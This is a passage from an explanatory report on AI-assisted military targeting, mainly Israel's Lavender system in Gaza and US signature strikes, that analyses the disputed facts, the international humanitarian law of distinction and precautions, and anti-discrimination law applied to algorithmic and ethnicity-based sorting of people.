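On the first question, the two sides may be partly describing the same thing, since a database can contain a score for each person. But in 2024 the IDF said that it used no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. That is very hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which an IDF officer described a machine-learning tool that does this. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

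The dispute about human control is harder to resolve because the IDF mostly cites its directives, which require an analyst to verify each target independently, while the officers describe what they did. A person who approves a target after 20 seconds has still formally made the decision, so the IDF's statement that AI has never independently selected a target could be true even if the officers' accounts are entirely accurate. Human Rights Watch, a severe critic of these tools, agrees that they are not autonomous weapons. Figures on how often officers rejected the software's recommendations would be much more informative, but the IDF has not released any, as i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026) points out.

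The military has a stronger case on collateral-damage estimates, which it says armies make to limit harm and international law requires. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* notes that even in Abraham's 2024 investigation, a strike depended on the estimate, and some attacks on suspected junior operatives did not go ahead. Matías Rott, an expert interviewed for the article, gave the example of software showing that a bomb from one side would damage a neighbouring building, while a bomb from the other would face open ground. So making an estimate is not evidence of a wish to kill civilians. How much it protects them depends on its accuracy and on how many deaths commanders will accept.

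The New York Times also reported the figure of 20 in December 2024, after reviewing military records and interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials. It described an order from the first day of the war that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Officers could still have been required to assess each strike within that limit, so the order is not quite the "automatic authorization" that the IDF denies. But the Times report makes it much less likely that the figure was one interviewee's misunderstanding.

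The claim about 500 deaths is weaker. i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026) reports the IDF's explanation that intelligence staff see early estimates for an area and may not know what precautions planners took later. The IDF also complains that the film gives no targets, dates, locations or casualty figures for the strikes it describes. The Guardian, which produced the film, replies that some interviewees took part in the final approval of strikes. It says it checked their accounts against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. This makes the testimony more credible in general, but without a date and a place, nobody else can check whether commanders approved a strike expecting 500 deaths.

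Some of the doubts apply to both sides. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by an analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems, though the evidence suggests that it used AI more for speed than for accuracy. In The Jerusalem Post's *Who is responsible for answering lingering IDF questions on Gaza strikes?*, an editor who considers the IDF the most humane army in the world still wants the press to challenge it with the fullest possible record.

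Casualty data offer another, imprecise test of the accounts. Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* (2025) summarises an investigation, again co-written by Abraham, into a leaked Israeli intelligence database. By May 2025 the database listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, about one in six of all the Palestinians killed. The 83% figure includes every other death, so it is too high if intelligence staff failed to identify some dead fighters. It also covers deaths from shelling, ground combat and every other kind of attack. One would expect a high civilian share from bombing low-ranking men in family homes, but the figure cannot show how many of those men Lavender had marked wrongly.

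### Sex, age and residence, but no ethnicity classifier

Sex is the best-documented demographic attribute in the targeting process. Officers reportedly used it to rule people out, and they judged it by listening to voices, without a classifier. Residence affected targeting in several ways. Frequent changes of address could raise suspicion, the family home was the preferred place to attack, and the estimate of civilian deaths depended on how many people had left the neighbourhood.

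The evidence on age is thinner. +972 Magazine reported that Lavender had marked some minors, and that operatives were normally over 17 but did not have to be. If so, Lavender could have marked a boy whose voice had broken, and the human check would not have excluded him.

Family ties may also have influenced whom Lavender flagged. It reportedly flagged some relatives of militants by mistake, and the data that Human Rights Watch found online listed the surnames of the largest extended families in each of the 620 blocks. A surname in Gaza can be a proxy for a person's clan and often for their neighbourhood, but nobody has shown that Lavender used surnames in this way.

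No public evidence shows that an ethnicity classifier was used at any stage of targeting, and one would have been redundant because almost everyone under surveillance in Gaza was Palestinian. If a model added five points to every Palestinian's score, their ranking would stay the same, with the same 37,000 people at the top. An ethnicity label helps to select people only if some of those being scored have it and others do not, as with Uyghurs in a mostly Han city.

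With Lavender, as with Red Wolf in the West Bank, Israel selected people by group before any software ran, when it decided whose calls, contacts and movements to collect. A ban on software that infers ethnicity would not have affected either system.

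## The law of distinction and algorithmic target selection

Staff who checked Lavender's output reportedly looked for a link to Hamas, but under the law of distinction a person may be attacked only if they are a fighter or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. Whether an army that attacks a civilian by mistake has broken the law depends on how much doubt it accepted and what it did to reduce that doubt.

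### The main rules and whom they bind

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states and occupations.

| Article | Rule | Does it bind non-parties as custom? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Distinguish civilians from combatants, and direct operations only against military objectives | Yes |
| 50(1) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian | Disputed |
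| 51(2) and (3) | Do not attack civilians, "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities" | Yes |
| 51(4) | Do not launch indiscriminate attacks | Yes |
| 51(5)(b) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality) | Yes |
| 57 | Take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify targets, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Yes |

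More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel are not, so the treaty does not bind the forces that used SKYNET, Maven and Lavender, but customary law does. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) considers the duty to verify targets likely to be customary law in civil wars as well as in wars between states. This matters because lawyers disagree about how to classify the fighting in Gaza.

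The presumption of civilian status is the least settled rule. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied in 2015 that customary international law contained such a presumption. Its July 2023 revision says commanders must presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Britain accepted the treaty rule in 1998 but declared that it applies only when substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

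### Members of armed groups and civilians who join in

An enemy may attack a state's soldiers at any time, even when they are asleep or cooking for the others. The exceptions include medics, chaplains and soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. This rule is harder to apply to armed groups because they seldom use uniforms or publish lists of members, and most of their fighters have no formal combatant status.

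A civilian who joins in the fighting loses protection only for as long as the participation lasts. The ICRC proposed a definition in its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which is influential but not binding. An act counts if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
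- It causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of an operation that does.
- Its purpose is to support one side against the other.

A farmer who plants a mine for an armed group meets all three criteria for direct participation in hostilities. An enemy may attack him while he is preparing to lay the mine, travelling to the site, laying it or returning, but not the next morning when he is back in his field.

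If fighters lost protection only while directly participating in hostilities, a full-time fighter would regain it every evening. The ICRC therefore treats people with a "continuous combat function" as members of a non-state group's armed forces, whom an enemy may attack at any time. The function must involve preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. Recruiters, financiers, propagandists and cooks remain civilians under this test, even if they work for the group every day.

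Critics such as the military lawyer Kenneth Watkin object that the ICRC's function-based test protects an armed group better than an army. For example, a state's uniformed cook is a lawful target at any time, but the group's cook is not. These critics would let an enemy attack any member of the group's military wing, as the United States does. The ICRC answers that membership of such a group is often informal and hard to see from outside, so a person's function is a safer guide. Its test would protect more civilians if attackers could tell cooks from fighters, but phone records and aerial video seldom show a person's role.

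Suppose an armed group's military wing has 1,000 members, of whom 800 fight and 200 cook, keep accounts or recruit. Software that identified exactly these 1,000 people would be 100% right under the membership test and 80% right under the ICRC's. Neither test would cover clerks or rescue workers who have only civilian jobs in a government that the group runs. Wolf calls the decision about which class of people an army may attack "legal qualification", and he found no indication that states leave it to software. Someone has to make that decision before anyone can measure a system's errors.

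### What a face match, a score and a group label can prove

A correct face match establishes who someone is, but Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, stresses that it does not establish legal status, which must come from other intelligence. Suppose a camera identifies a man whose file describes him as a rocket engineer for an armed group. The match is useful only if the file is still accurate. If he left the group two years ago, he is a civilian again, and killing him for what he did before would be punishment, which the rules on attack do not permit. Identity is also irrelevant when a person's conduct alone makes them a target, as when a soldier sees a stranger planting a mine.

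A behavioural score is evidence of a person's status, though often weak evidence. Wolf distinguishes between features that make a person a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, and proxies that tend to accompany those features. Even a uniform is a proxy, since soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the armed forces. But uniforms usually correlate with membership so strongly that nobody needs further evidence.

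Software can combine many weak proxies into a stronger one. In Wolf's hypothetical example, a person who shows all ten of a system's features has a 90% probability of being a fighter. For someone who shows nine, the probability is 75% or 80%, depending on which feature is missing, but it might fall to 0.1% if the missing feature is being male. Such a combination could in principle be as reliable as a uniform, but civilians can't avoid it as they can avoid wearing an enemy army's uniform, because they cannot know which phone habits an algorithm associates with enemy fighters.

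A demographic trait alone does not establish a person's identity or status. Even if every fighter comes from one large ethnic group, most of its members are still civilians, just as most military-age men are. The trait is far more informative for ruling people out, because nobody outside such a group would be a fighter.

Armies can use demographic categories to decide whom to check rather than whom to attack. US or Afghan forces could require any male between 15 and 70 in unsecured parts of Afghanistan to undergo a biometric scan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*. Such a rule raises questions of discrimination and privacy, but it would breach the law of distinction only if soldiers treated being a male of that age as enough to justify an attack.

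Software can also learn a demographic rule that nobody programmed. Wolf describes a model trained on data in which most fighters belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The model may learn to treat the first group's appearance or dress as a sign of being a fighter. If an army then uses the model where civilians and fighters both belong to that group, the model will tend to flag civilians as fighters.

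### Which signatures justified a strike

American signature strikes raised the same issues before machine learning became prominent in targeting. Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, wrote that scholars had paid almost no attention to the legality of these strikes. In a lecture based on the article, reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013), he proposed asking whether the behaviour, if it occurred, would make a person a lawful target, and whether there was enough evidence that this person was engaged in it. A strike is lawful only if the answer to both questions is yes.

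| Signature | Heller's view | Limits or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Lawful | Merely being armed is not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen are |
| A known al-Qaeda compound | Lawful | If civilians mainly use it, only while it has a military use |
| Military-age males in an area of known terrorist activity | Never lawful | The evidence is too weak |
| Consorting with known militants | Never lawful | The evidence is too weak |
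| Armed men in trucks in an area al-Qaeda controls | Never lawful | The evidence is too weak |
| "Facilitating" terrorism | Depends on the act | Guiding fighters or supplying ammunition during hostilities counts; recruiting, financing, feeding or housing them does not |

Small differences in a signature can change whether it identifies a lawful target. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collects descriptions that officials gave to the press. One official described people assembling a car bomb, which is plainly hostile if observers saw it correctly. Another described armed militants travelling by truck towards the war in Afghanistan. Their destination is evidence that would be missing if the same men were driving through territory al-Qaeda holds. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, gave a far looser definition: "a male between the ages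 of 20 and 40".

Heller's second question is often the harder one. He noted that drones cannot reliably tell individuals apart in crowded cities or under trees. Establishing that someone belongs to an armed group takes observation over time, intercepted communications and human sources. Agencies are unlikely to spend that effort on the low- and middle-ranking militants whom signature strikes mostly hit. Heller relied on press accounts because the US government kept its signatures and evidence secret. He also doubted that IHL governed all the strikes, and outside armed conflict the stricter human rights rules on killing would apply.

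The two questions also apply to a system like SKYNET, but the first changes. Regular trips to Lahore and frequent changes of SIM card would not make anyone a lawful target, even if both were certain. The first question is therefore whether the class of people the model is meant to identify is a lawful target, and the second is how reliably the score identifies members of that class. Al-Qaeda's couriers might be lawful targets if they carried operational orders, since the ICRC counts transmitting tactical intelligence as direct participation in hostilities, but the score would still have to identify them reliably.

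### How certain an attacker must be

IHL does not require absolute certainty, but no treaty states how much doubt is acceptable. Heller observed in 2013 that there was no international standard, and Wolf raises the same question in 2025 without proposing a figure. The three main ways to answer it each treat a list that is 90% correct differently.

One option is a fixed minimum probability for every target, such as "more likely than not" or 95%. A list that is 90% correct would meet the first standard but not the second. A fixed minimum is predictable, and a commander could not lower it when there were too few targets.

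A 90% minimum would have different results depending on whether it applied to the whole list or to each person. Suppose a list has 1,000 names. The evidence is strong for 800 of them, of whom 97% are fighters, and weak for the other 200, of whom 62% are fighters. The list then contains 900 fighters and 100 civilians, so it would meet the minimum on average and the army could attack everyone on it. If the minimum applied to each person, the army would have to remove the 200 weak cases, which include 76 of the 100 civilians. Articles 50 and 51 protect each person, so an average is not enough if the army can separate strong cases from weak ones.

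On the sliding-scale view, the certainty required depends on the stakes. The ICRC's 2009 guidance partly supports this view. It rejects the standard of proof used in criminal trials and refers to the certainty an attacker can reasonably achieve, given the intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a wrong decision would cause to troops or civilians.

A simplified formula expresses the idea. Let p be the probability that the person is a fighter, V the value of stopping a fighter and C the harm of killing a civilian by mistake. An attack is justified only if:

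p × V > (1 − p) × C

At 90%, V must be more than one-ninth of C. Attacking a man who seems about to launch a rocket at a town would probably meet that condition. Attacking a junior member asleep at home might not, especially if the army could watch him for another day.

Nobody can measure V or C, and commanders have a reason to overrate their targets. The scale also gives the least protection to civilians who happen to resemble important people. Wolf's account of the law suggests that an attacker may consider military disadvantages when deciding which precautions are feasible, but may not use them to excuse an attack that falls below the minimum standard of distinction.

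The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a "reasonable commander" test in *Galić* (2003), a case about the siege of Sarajevo. It held that an attacker may not target a person unless it is reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and with the information available, that the person is a combatant. This test has the best support in case law. Israel's Supreme Court set a demanding version in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, which required the army to have thoroughly verified information about the identity and activities of any civilian it meant to attack.

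Under this test, 90% could be enough for soldiers under fire who have no way to learn more. It would be much harder to defend if an officer knew that one name in ten was wrong, had time to investigate and did not open a file that would have exposed the mistake. The test's drawback is that reasonable people disagree. Andersin cites a 2020 experiment in which academic and military experts could not agree on the maximum acceptable loss of civilian life in an attack. That experiment was about proportionality, but judgements about doubt may vary just as much. It is also unclear what a reasonable commander should know about software, since IHL does not specify a level of technical training.

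Some militaries adopt stricter standards as policy. U.S. Africa Command treats everyone in its area as a protected civilian unless it has positively identified them as a legitimate target. It also requires "near certainty" that the identified target is the intended one. The second requirement concerns identity, so it would not protect a civilian whom analysts had wrongly placed on a target list and then correctly located.

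All three approaches apply to one attack at a time, but software produces lists of targets. If an army attacks 1,000 people who are each 90% likely to be fighters, it should expect to kill about 100 civilians it mistook for fighters, even if every attack passes the test. The treaty does not state whether knowing this in advance makes the whole campaign unlawful. Wolf argues that using a method with an extremely high error rate may amount to indiscriminate attack if human reviewers do not correct the errors. For lower error rates, the duty to verify matters more.

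### Precautions at every stage

Wolf divides the use of a targeting system into stages and finds that each can put civilians at risk. Lawyers can misjudge which class of people an army may attack. Planners can choose an unreliable method or misleading features. The software or its reviewer can misclassify someone, and the army can mistake another person for the person who was classified. He argues that the duty to do everything feasible applies throughout, because careful work at one stage is useless if the next is careless. In 1999, for example, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the embassy for another building.

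An army cannot rely only on the person who approves each target. Its first precaution should be to measure how many of the people a system flags are civilians. Without that figure, nobody can judge whether the method is lawful or what a further safeguard would achieve.

"Feasible" means practicable, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf gives the example of a more complex model that would halve the errors but take longer to run. If 200 of every 1,000 flagged people are civilians, this model would spare 100 of them, compared with five if only ten are civilians. The delay is the same in both cases, so the law is more likely to require the more complex model when more civilians are flagged.

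Choosing a threshold involves a similar trade-off, because a lower one finds more fighters but also leads to more civilian deaths. Military officers can legitimately prefer a lower threshold, but they must weigh those deaths, and wanting a longer list of targets is a poor reason on its own.

Human review is a further precaution because a reviewer can reject the software's mistakes. Reviewers of Lavender's targets reportedly checked only the target's sex, which Andersin considers seriously concerning under IHL because such a check does not assess legal status. She acknowledges that the law sets no minimum time for review. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm the identity of a well-documented commander, but not to decide whether an unfamiliar man is a fighter or a policeman.

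### The dispute over facial recognition

Defenders of facial recognition for targeting argue that IHL does not prohibit it as such, and that an army planning to attack a particular person must make sure it has found the right one. They say a camera may do this more safely than soldiers who have to approach the target, and it does not tire. Their argument assumes that other intelligence has already established that the person is a lawful target, and that the attack would not cause excessive civilian harm. They also want a high threshold for accepting a match and, with current technology in difficult conditions, human confirmation.

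Soldiers must actually confirm a match before they fire. If they fire as soon as a drone reports one, the attack is legally little different from one by a drone that fires by itself. The defenders accept that a mistaken match could make an attack unlawful if the army used a tool it should have known was unreliable. But if the man wrongly matched is another fighter, the mistake does not by itself breach the rule of distinction.

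Andersin cites a US government audit which found that American forces used biometrics of various kinds to capture or kill 1,700 people between 2008 and 2017. She agrees with much of the defenders' case, and accepts that an army with the technology arguably must use it to verify identities. Her objections concern the conditions in which armies would use it. Dust, shadows and bad angles make false matches more likely in a crowded place like Gaza. Commanders may not understand why a system recommends someone, and a rapid flow of recommendations encourages them to approve attacks instead of looking for contrary evidence.

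Andersin's main example, Lavender, supports her argument by showing how a formal human decision can become a brief check, which the defenders' ideal cases leave out. But it also weakens the argument, because no public evidence shows that Lavender used face matches, so its reported errors are not evidence about facial recognition. Andersin also writes that if the army had attacked everyone on the list, the 10% wrongly marked would have been "unlawfully targeted". But a mistaken attack is unlawful only if the army accepted too much doubt or failed to take feasible precautions.

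Both positions allow a face match to confirm the identity of a known fighter, but not to establish that a stranger is one. They differ mainly on whether armies at war will keep to the conditions. The reported practice in Gaza supports Andersin on that point, although it comes from one army in one war.

### How bias affects the legality of an attack

SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) examines systems that perform worse for some groups than for others. It draws on five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases, so it analyzes legal risks but does not measure how often biased systems cause harm. Bias can cause harm in two ways, by making a system mistake a civilian for a target or fail to detect a civilian.

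The first kind of error affects distinction because a system may mistake civilians for fighters. Bruun and Bo, two SIPRI researchers, give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. Groups of armed men may be hunting or celebrating. A person with a hearing or intellectual impairment may not respond to an order, or may shout, and software trained on data that excludes such people could classify this behavior as hostile.

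Bias can also prevent a weapon from recognising a surrender. The workshop considered a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it looks for a target, which would not fire if it detected a person with their arms raised above their head. People in some cultures may surrender with other gestures, and training data contain few examples of surrender of any kind. Most participants agreed that a weapon unable to recognise local ways of surrendering could not lawfully attack people.

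Lawyers disagree about how general a target profile may be. Some think distinction requires assessing each person in context, while others believe IHL gives armies broad discretion. SIPRI takes a middle position. It concludes that group traits and stereotyped behaviour are unlikely to be enough by themselves, and that an unreasonable criterion that causes foreseeable, systematic errors may violate IHL. By that standard, a rule about prepaid phones could be defensible at first and become unlawful once the army learns who else uses them.

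If a targeting system misses civilians, a proportionality assessment that relies on it will underestimate the expected harm. Suppose software estimates the number of residents from active phones, and two streets each have 100 residents. One street has 90 active phones and the other, which is poorer, has 40. The software would estimate less than half as many civilians in the poorer street, so an attack there would look less harmful than it would be. Old data cause similar errors. SIPRI reports that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during conflict, and many of them cannot leave quickly.

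Strikes can kill more bystanders than people wrongly listed as targets. If an army carries out 100 strikes from a list that is 90% correct, and each strike kills its target and five bystanders, ten civilians die because they were misidentified and 500 because they were nearby. A biased count of the residents near a target could therefore do more damage than a biased target list.

Bias bears most directly on the duty to take precautions. A commander who relied in good faith on a plausible estimate may not have violated distinction or proportionality, but a negligent failure to take reasonable steps can breach Article 57 even without intent to harm. SIPRI argues that using data that omit part of the population would be such a failure. Bruun and Bo conclude that reducing bias may be a legal obligation, though states have yet to specify what it involves. Andersin reports, from a 2021 assessment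 by an American task force, that the Israeli military lacked data to train its algorithms on what is not a target. Without such data, developers cannot properly measure how often a system would flag civilians.

An army can only make its data more representative, and a system more accurate for a minority, by collecting more information about that minority. This information could also help the army monitor or persecute its members.

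### Whether better verification tools would protect civilians

Human judgement is also biased. Andersin cites an experiment in which US cadets were quicker to decide to shoot when shown images of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Wolf sees no inherent reason why a method that uses AI must make more mistakes than one that does not. If an available tool demonstrably reduces errors with little military disadvantage, the duty to do "everything feasible" could require an army to use it.

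The benefit is clearest when a tool can only remove people from a list. Suppose a list contains 900 fighters and 100 civilians. A second check uses different evidence, such as recent observation, and rejects 90 of the fighters and 70 of the civilians. This leaves 810 fighters and 30 civilians, raising the share of fighters from 90% to about 96%. A demographic classifier could also do this, for instance by flagging that a target may be a child. Its errors would remove some fighters from the list but would not add any civilians.

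A tool that proposes new targets can increase the number of civilians attacked by mistake, even if it is more accurate. An army that attacks 100 people from a list that is 90% correct will attack about ten civilians by mistake. If it instead attacks 1,000 people from a list that is 96% correct, it will attack about 40. The law of distinction would treat the second campaign as more careful, because its rules apply to each attack and do not limit the number of attacks.

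## The law of discrimination and sorting people by group

Armies and police mostly use demographic labels to decide whom to stop, search, register or detain, not whom to attack. The rules against discrimination, rather than the law of distinction, govern those decisions in war and in peace. These rules can apply even to software that never records anyone's ethnicity.

### Adverse distinction

IHL prohibits adverse distinction, which means treating protected people worse because of race, religion, sex or a similar ground. The ban appears in several treaties and in customary law.

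| Rule | Whom it protects | Grounds it lists |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3 common to the Geneva Conventions (1949) | In a civil war, people who take no active part in the fighting, including fighters who have surrendered or are wounded | Race, colour, religion or faith, sex, birth, wealth and similar criteria |
| Article 27, Fourth Geneva Convention (1949) | Mainly enemy nationals and residents of occupied territory, when in a party's power | "In particular" race, religion and political opinion |
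| Article 75, Additional Protocol I (1977) | Anyone in a party's power, in a war between states or an occupation, who has no better protection | The grounds in common Article 3, plus language, opinion, national or social origin and other status |
| Rule 88 of customary IHL | Civilians in a party's power and people out of combat, in any armed conflict | The same as Article 75 |

None of the lists names ethnicity, but all are open-ended, and "race" in these treaties is usually read broadly enough to include it. Rule 88 comes from the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, which prosecutors reproduced in the Special Court for Sierra Leone's *Additional Prosecution Authorities for the Prosecution Final Trial Brief* (2006). The study found no state that claimed any part of IHL permits adverse distinction.

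Not every distinction is adverse. The ICRC's online casebook gives the example of triage, in which medics treat the most badly wounded first. Dvaladze (2024), in *Equality and Non-Discrimination in Armed Conflict*, a discussion of his book with four other lawyers, argues that adverse distinction means the same as discrimination in human rights law. Breitegger, an ICRC lawyer who took part, sets out the test in four parts:

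- A person receives worse treatment than others, or the same treatment affects them worse.
- Their situation is similar to that of the people who fare better, or it differs in a way that the identical treatment ignores.
- The difference rests on a prohibited ground.
- It has no objective and reasonable justification.

Intent is not part of the test. Administrative convenience and popular stereotypes do not count as justifications.

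Suppose soldiers at the checkpoint search every car whose driver the software labels "group B" and no others. Article 27 allows an army to take security measures that the war makes necessary, and searching all cars after a bombing would probably qualify. Searching only group B's cars because the bombers came from group B is much harder to justify, since almost nobody in the group is a bomber.

### Does the rule limit the choice of targets?

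Bruun and Bo consider the ban on adverse distinction well established for people in a party's power but less clear for targeting. The texts more directly support the narrow reading, under which the ban covers only people in a party's power. Article 75 of Additional Protocol I expressly covers such people, as does the chapter of the customary law study containing Rule 88. The Protocol's rules on attack do not mention adverse distinction. *Addressing the Non-Homogenous Nature*, a student paper on the debate, accepts that states generally invoke the ban for people they hold or control.

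The paper nevertheless favours the broad reading. It cites Article 49(4) of the Protocol, which links the rules on attack to Part II of the Fourth Geneva Convention. Article 13 of that Convention extends Part II to the whole population without adverse distinction. It also cites the Protocol's preamble, which calls for its full application to all protected persons. In practice, Canada's military manual treats non-discrimination as an operational principle, and the UN General Assembly called on Myanmar in 2006 and 2007 to stop military operations targeting civilians in ethnic areas.

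Neither treaty argument is conclusive. The preamble goes on to forbid distinctions based on the nature of the conflict or the parties' causes, not on race or sex. Article 13 sets out whom Part II protects, and Part II mostly concerns hospitals, safety zones and children. The broad reading is better seen as a reasonable proposal that states have not clearly accepted.

The dispute matters when an army chooses among lawful targets. Suppose an army tries to capture fighters from group A but bombs equally dangerous fighters from group B. Both are lawful targets, so only a rule against discrimination would address the difference in treatment. The dispute makes no difference when an army attacks civilians because of their ethnicity, since the law of distinction already forbids that.

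It could also matter for bystanders. Suppose planning software accepts 15 civilian deaths per strike in group B's districts but only two in group A's, for targets of equal value. Each strike might pass a proportionality assessment on its own, yet the policy would give less weight to group B's lives. Breitegger warns that this kind of discrimination is hard to prove, because a court would have to compare similar attacks and know the military advantage expected from each. Software could make it easier to prove, since the two limits would be in its settings.

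Unintended differences in harm are even more contentious. *Gendered Impacts of Armed Conflict and Implications for the Application of IHL* (ICRC, 2022) describes a proposal to treat an attack as potentially unlawful if it would foreseeably harm women and girls more than men and boys. The more common view is that such a difference does not make the attack disproportionate.

Men can be at a disadvantage too. The ICRC observes that, when in doubt, attackers are more likely to take men for combatants and women for civilians. Dvaladze concludes that choosing targets by such prejudices breaches both the ban on adverse distinction and the law of distinction. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, describes the male-voice check on Lavender's targets as part of a practice of categorising all men as militants. That overstates what the officers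 reported, because they used the check on a list that the software had already narrowed down. But the check did protect the sexes unequally, because it would take a wrongly listed woman off the list and gave a wrongly listed man no equivalent safeguard.

### Discrimination by purpose or effect

The 1965 International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (ICERD) has the most useful definition of racial discrimination for assessing classifiers. It covers any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of human rights in public life. A Uyghur alarm distinguishes people by ethnicity on purpose, because its developers designed it to find Uyghurs.

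ICERD does not list religion or sex as grounds of discrimination, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does. Its Article 26 guarantees equality before the law and equal protection of the law. A government may suspend some Covenant rights in an emergency, but not in a way that discriminates solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion.

Under the Covenant, different treatment is lawful if the criteria are reasonable and objective and the aim is legitimate. Courts also ask whether the measure is proportionate, meaning that its benefits justify the harm and a less harmful measure would not achieve the aim. Preventing bombings is a legitimate aim, so disputes over security systems are usually about whether the criteria are reasonable and objective and whether the measure is proportionate.

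In 1999, Russian police at a checkpoint refused to let a Chechen lawyer drive into a neighbouring region because they had an oral order to turn back Chechens. In *Timishev v. Russia* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that no difference in treatment based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin could be justified in a democratic society. Russian identity papers did not state ethnicity, so the order also affected people who merely looked or sounded Chechen to the police. The court treated discrimination based on perceived ethnicity as racial discrimination too. By that reasoning, a driver whom software wrongly labels as a member of an ethnic group can complain of discrimination just as a real member can.

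A decision can be discriminatory even if the ethnic label is only one of the reasons for it. In its 2020 recommendation on racial profiling, the committee that monitors ICERD used a definition that covers police reliance on ethnicity "to any degree". If the driver at the checkpoint would have scored 58 without the label, below the threshold of 60, the label decided the outcome, even though it contributed only six of his 64 points.

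### Why removing the ethnicity field is not enough

The system in the earlier example of a million adults had no ethnicity field, but it gave weight to travel through a border area. As a result, it wrongly flagged 5.5% of civilians in group B, compared with 0.5% of other civilians.

A gap this wide needs a justification, and whether there is one depends on how much the travel feature helps the system find fighters. With the feature, the system finds 900 fighters in group B and wrongly flags 5,445 of its civilians. Suppose that without it, the system would find 880 fighters and wrongly flag 1,485 civilians. Keeping the feature would then mean flagging 3,960 more civilians to find 20 more fighters, which would be hard to defend if soldiers detain everyone flagged. If the system would find only 300 fighters without the feature, the government would have a stronger case for keeping it. It would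 still have to consider alternatives, such as asking flagged people a few questions instead of detaining them.

Statistics alone may not prove a violation. In January 2024 the ICJ ruled on Ukraine's case against Russia over its treatment of people in Crimea. The court held that an apparently neutral measure can be racial discrimination if convincing evidence shows that it harms one group disproportionately, unless reasons unrelated to ethnicity explain the effect. It was not convinced that Russia had searched and detained Crimean Tatars because of their ethnic origin, but it did find a breach in how Russia had run Ukrainian-language schooling.

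A government could use this ruling to argue that its software responds to security risks that are more common in one group. The argument is weaker when the risk indicators describe the group's ordinary life. Software that flags people for praying, growing a beard or phoning relatives abroad will pick out Uyghurs far more often than Han Chinese, and none of these behaviours is good evidence of a planned attack. The argument is weaker still when officials collect the data mainly from one group.

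### When discrimination becomes a crime

A state can violate ICERD without any official committing an international crime. The crimes closest to discriminatory sorting are persecution and apartheid, which the International Criminal Court's statute lists as crimes against humanity. Each has its own elements, in addition to those that all crimes against humanity share.

| Crime | Element | What a classifier's records could prove |
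|---|---|---|
| Both | A widespread or systematic attack on civilians under a state's or organisation's policy; mass detention can qualify | Scale and central planning, if many cities used the same alerts |
| Both | The accused knew of the attack | Little, unless they show who received which reports |
| Persecution | Intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights, contrary to international law | Only the link between an alert and what followed, such as an arrest |
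| Persecution | Selection because of the group's identity, on political, racial, ethnic, religious, gender or similar grounds | A great deal, if the output names the group |
| Persecution | A connection with another crime in the court's jurisdiction | Only that the system helped to select that crime's victims |
| Apartheid | Inhumane acts similar in character to other crimes against humanity | Only the link between an alert and such an act |
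| Apartheid | A regime of systematic oppression and domination by one racial group over another | How officials sorted people; laws and orders are better evidence of the regime |
| Apartheid | Intent to maintain that regime | Little, unless design documents state the purpose |

A log full of "Uyghur" alerts would be strong evidence that police selected people by ethnicity. The software's error rate would matter little, because even an inaccurate label shows whom the police were looking for. The log would not prove that anything happened to the people it flagged. An alert that leads to a brief identity check may be unlawful discrimination, but it is far from a severe deprivation of rights.

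Persecution requires proof that the accused intended to target the group, so a discriminatory effect is not enough. If software relies on proxies for group membership, prosecutors need other evidence of intent, such as a memo showing that managers knew the system flagged almost exclusively members of one group and wanted that result. Evidence that managers merely kept using the system after being warned of this pattern would be weaker.

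Additional Protocol I also lists apartheid among its grave breaches, along with other inhuman and degrading practices that outrage personal dignity and are based on racial discrimination. The Protocol classifies grave breaches as war crimes, and its parties must prosecute or extradite suspects. Unlike a crime against humanity, a grave breach does not require a widespread or systematic attack, so a deliberate practice at a single checkpoint could qualify if it were degrading enough. But the Protocol does not cover civil wars, and it does not bind Israel or the United States.

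### The UN human rights office on Xinjiang

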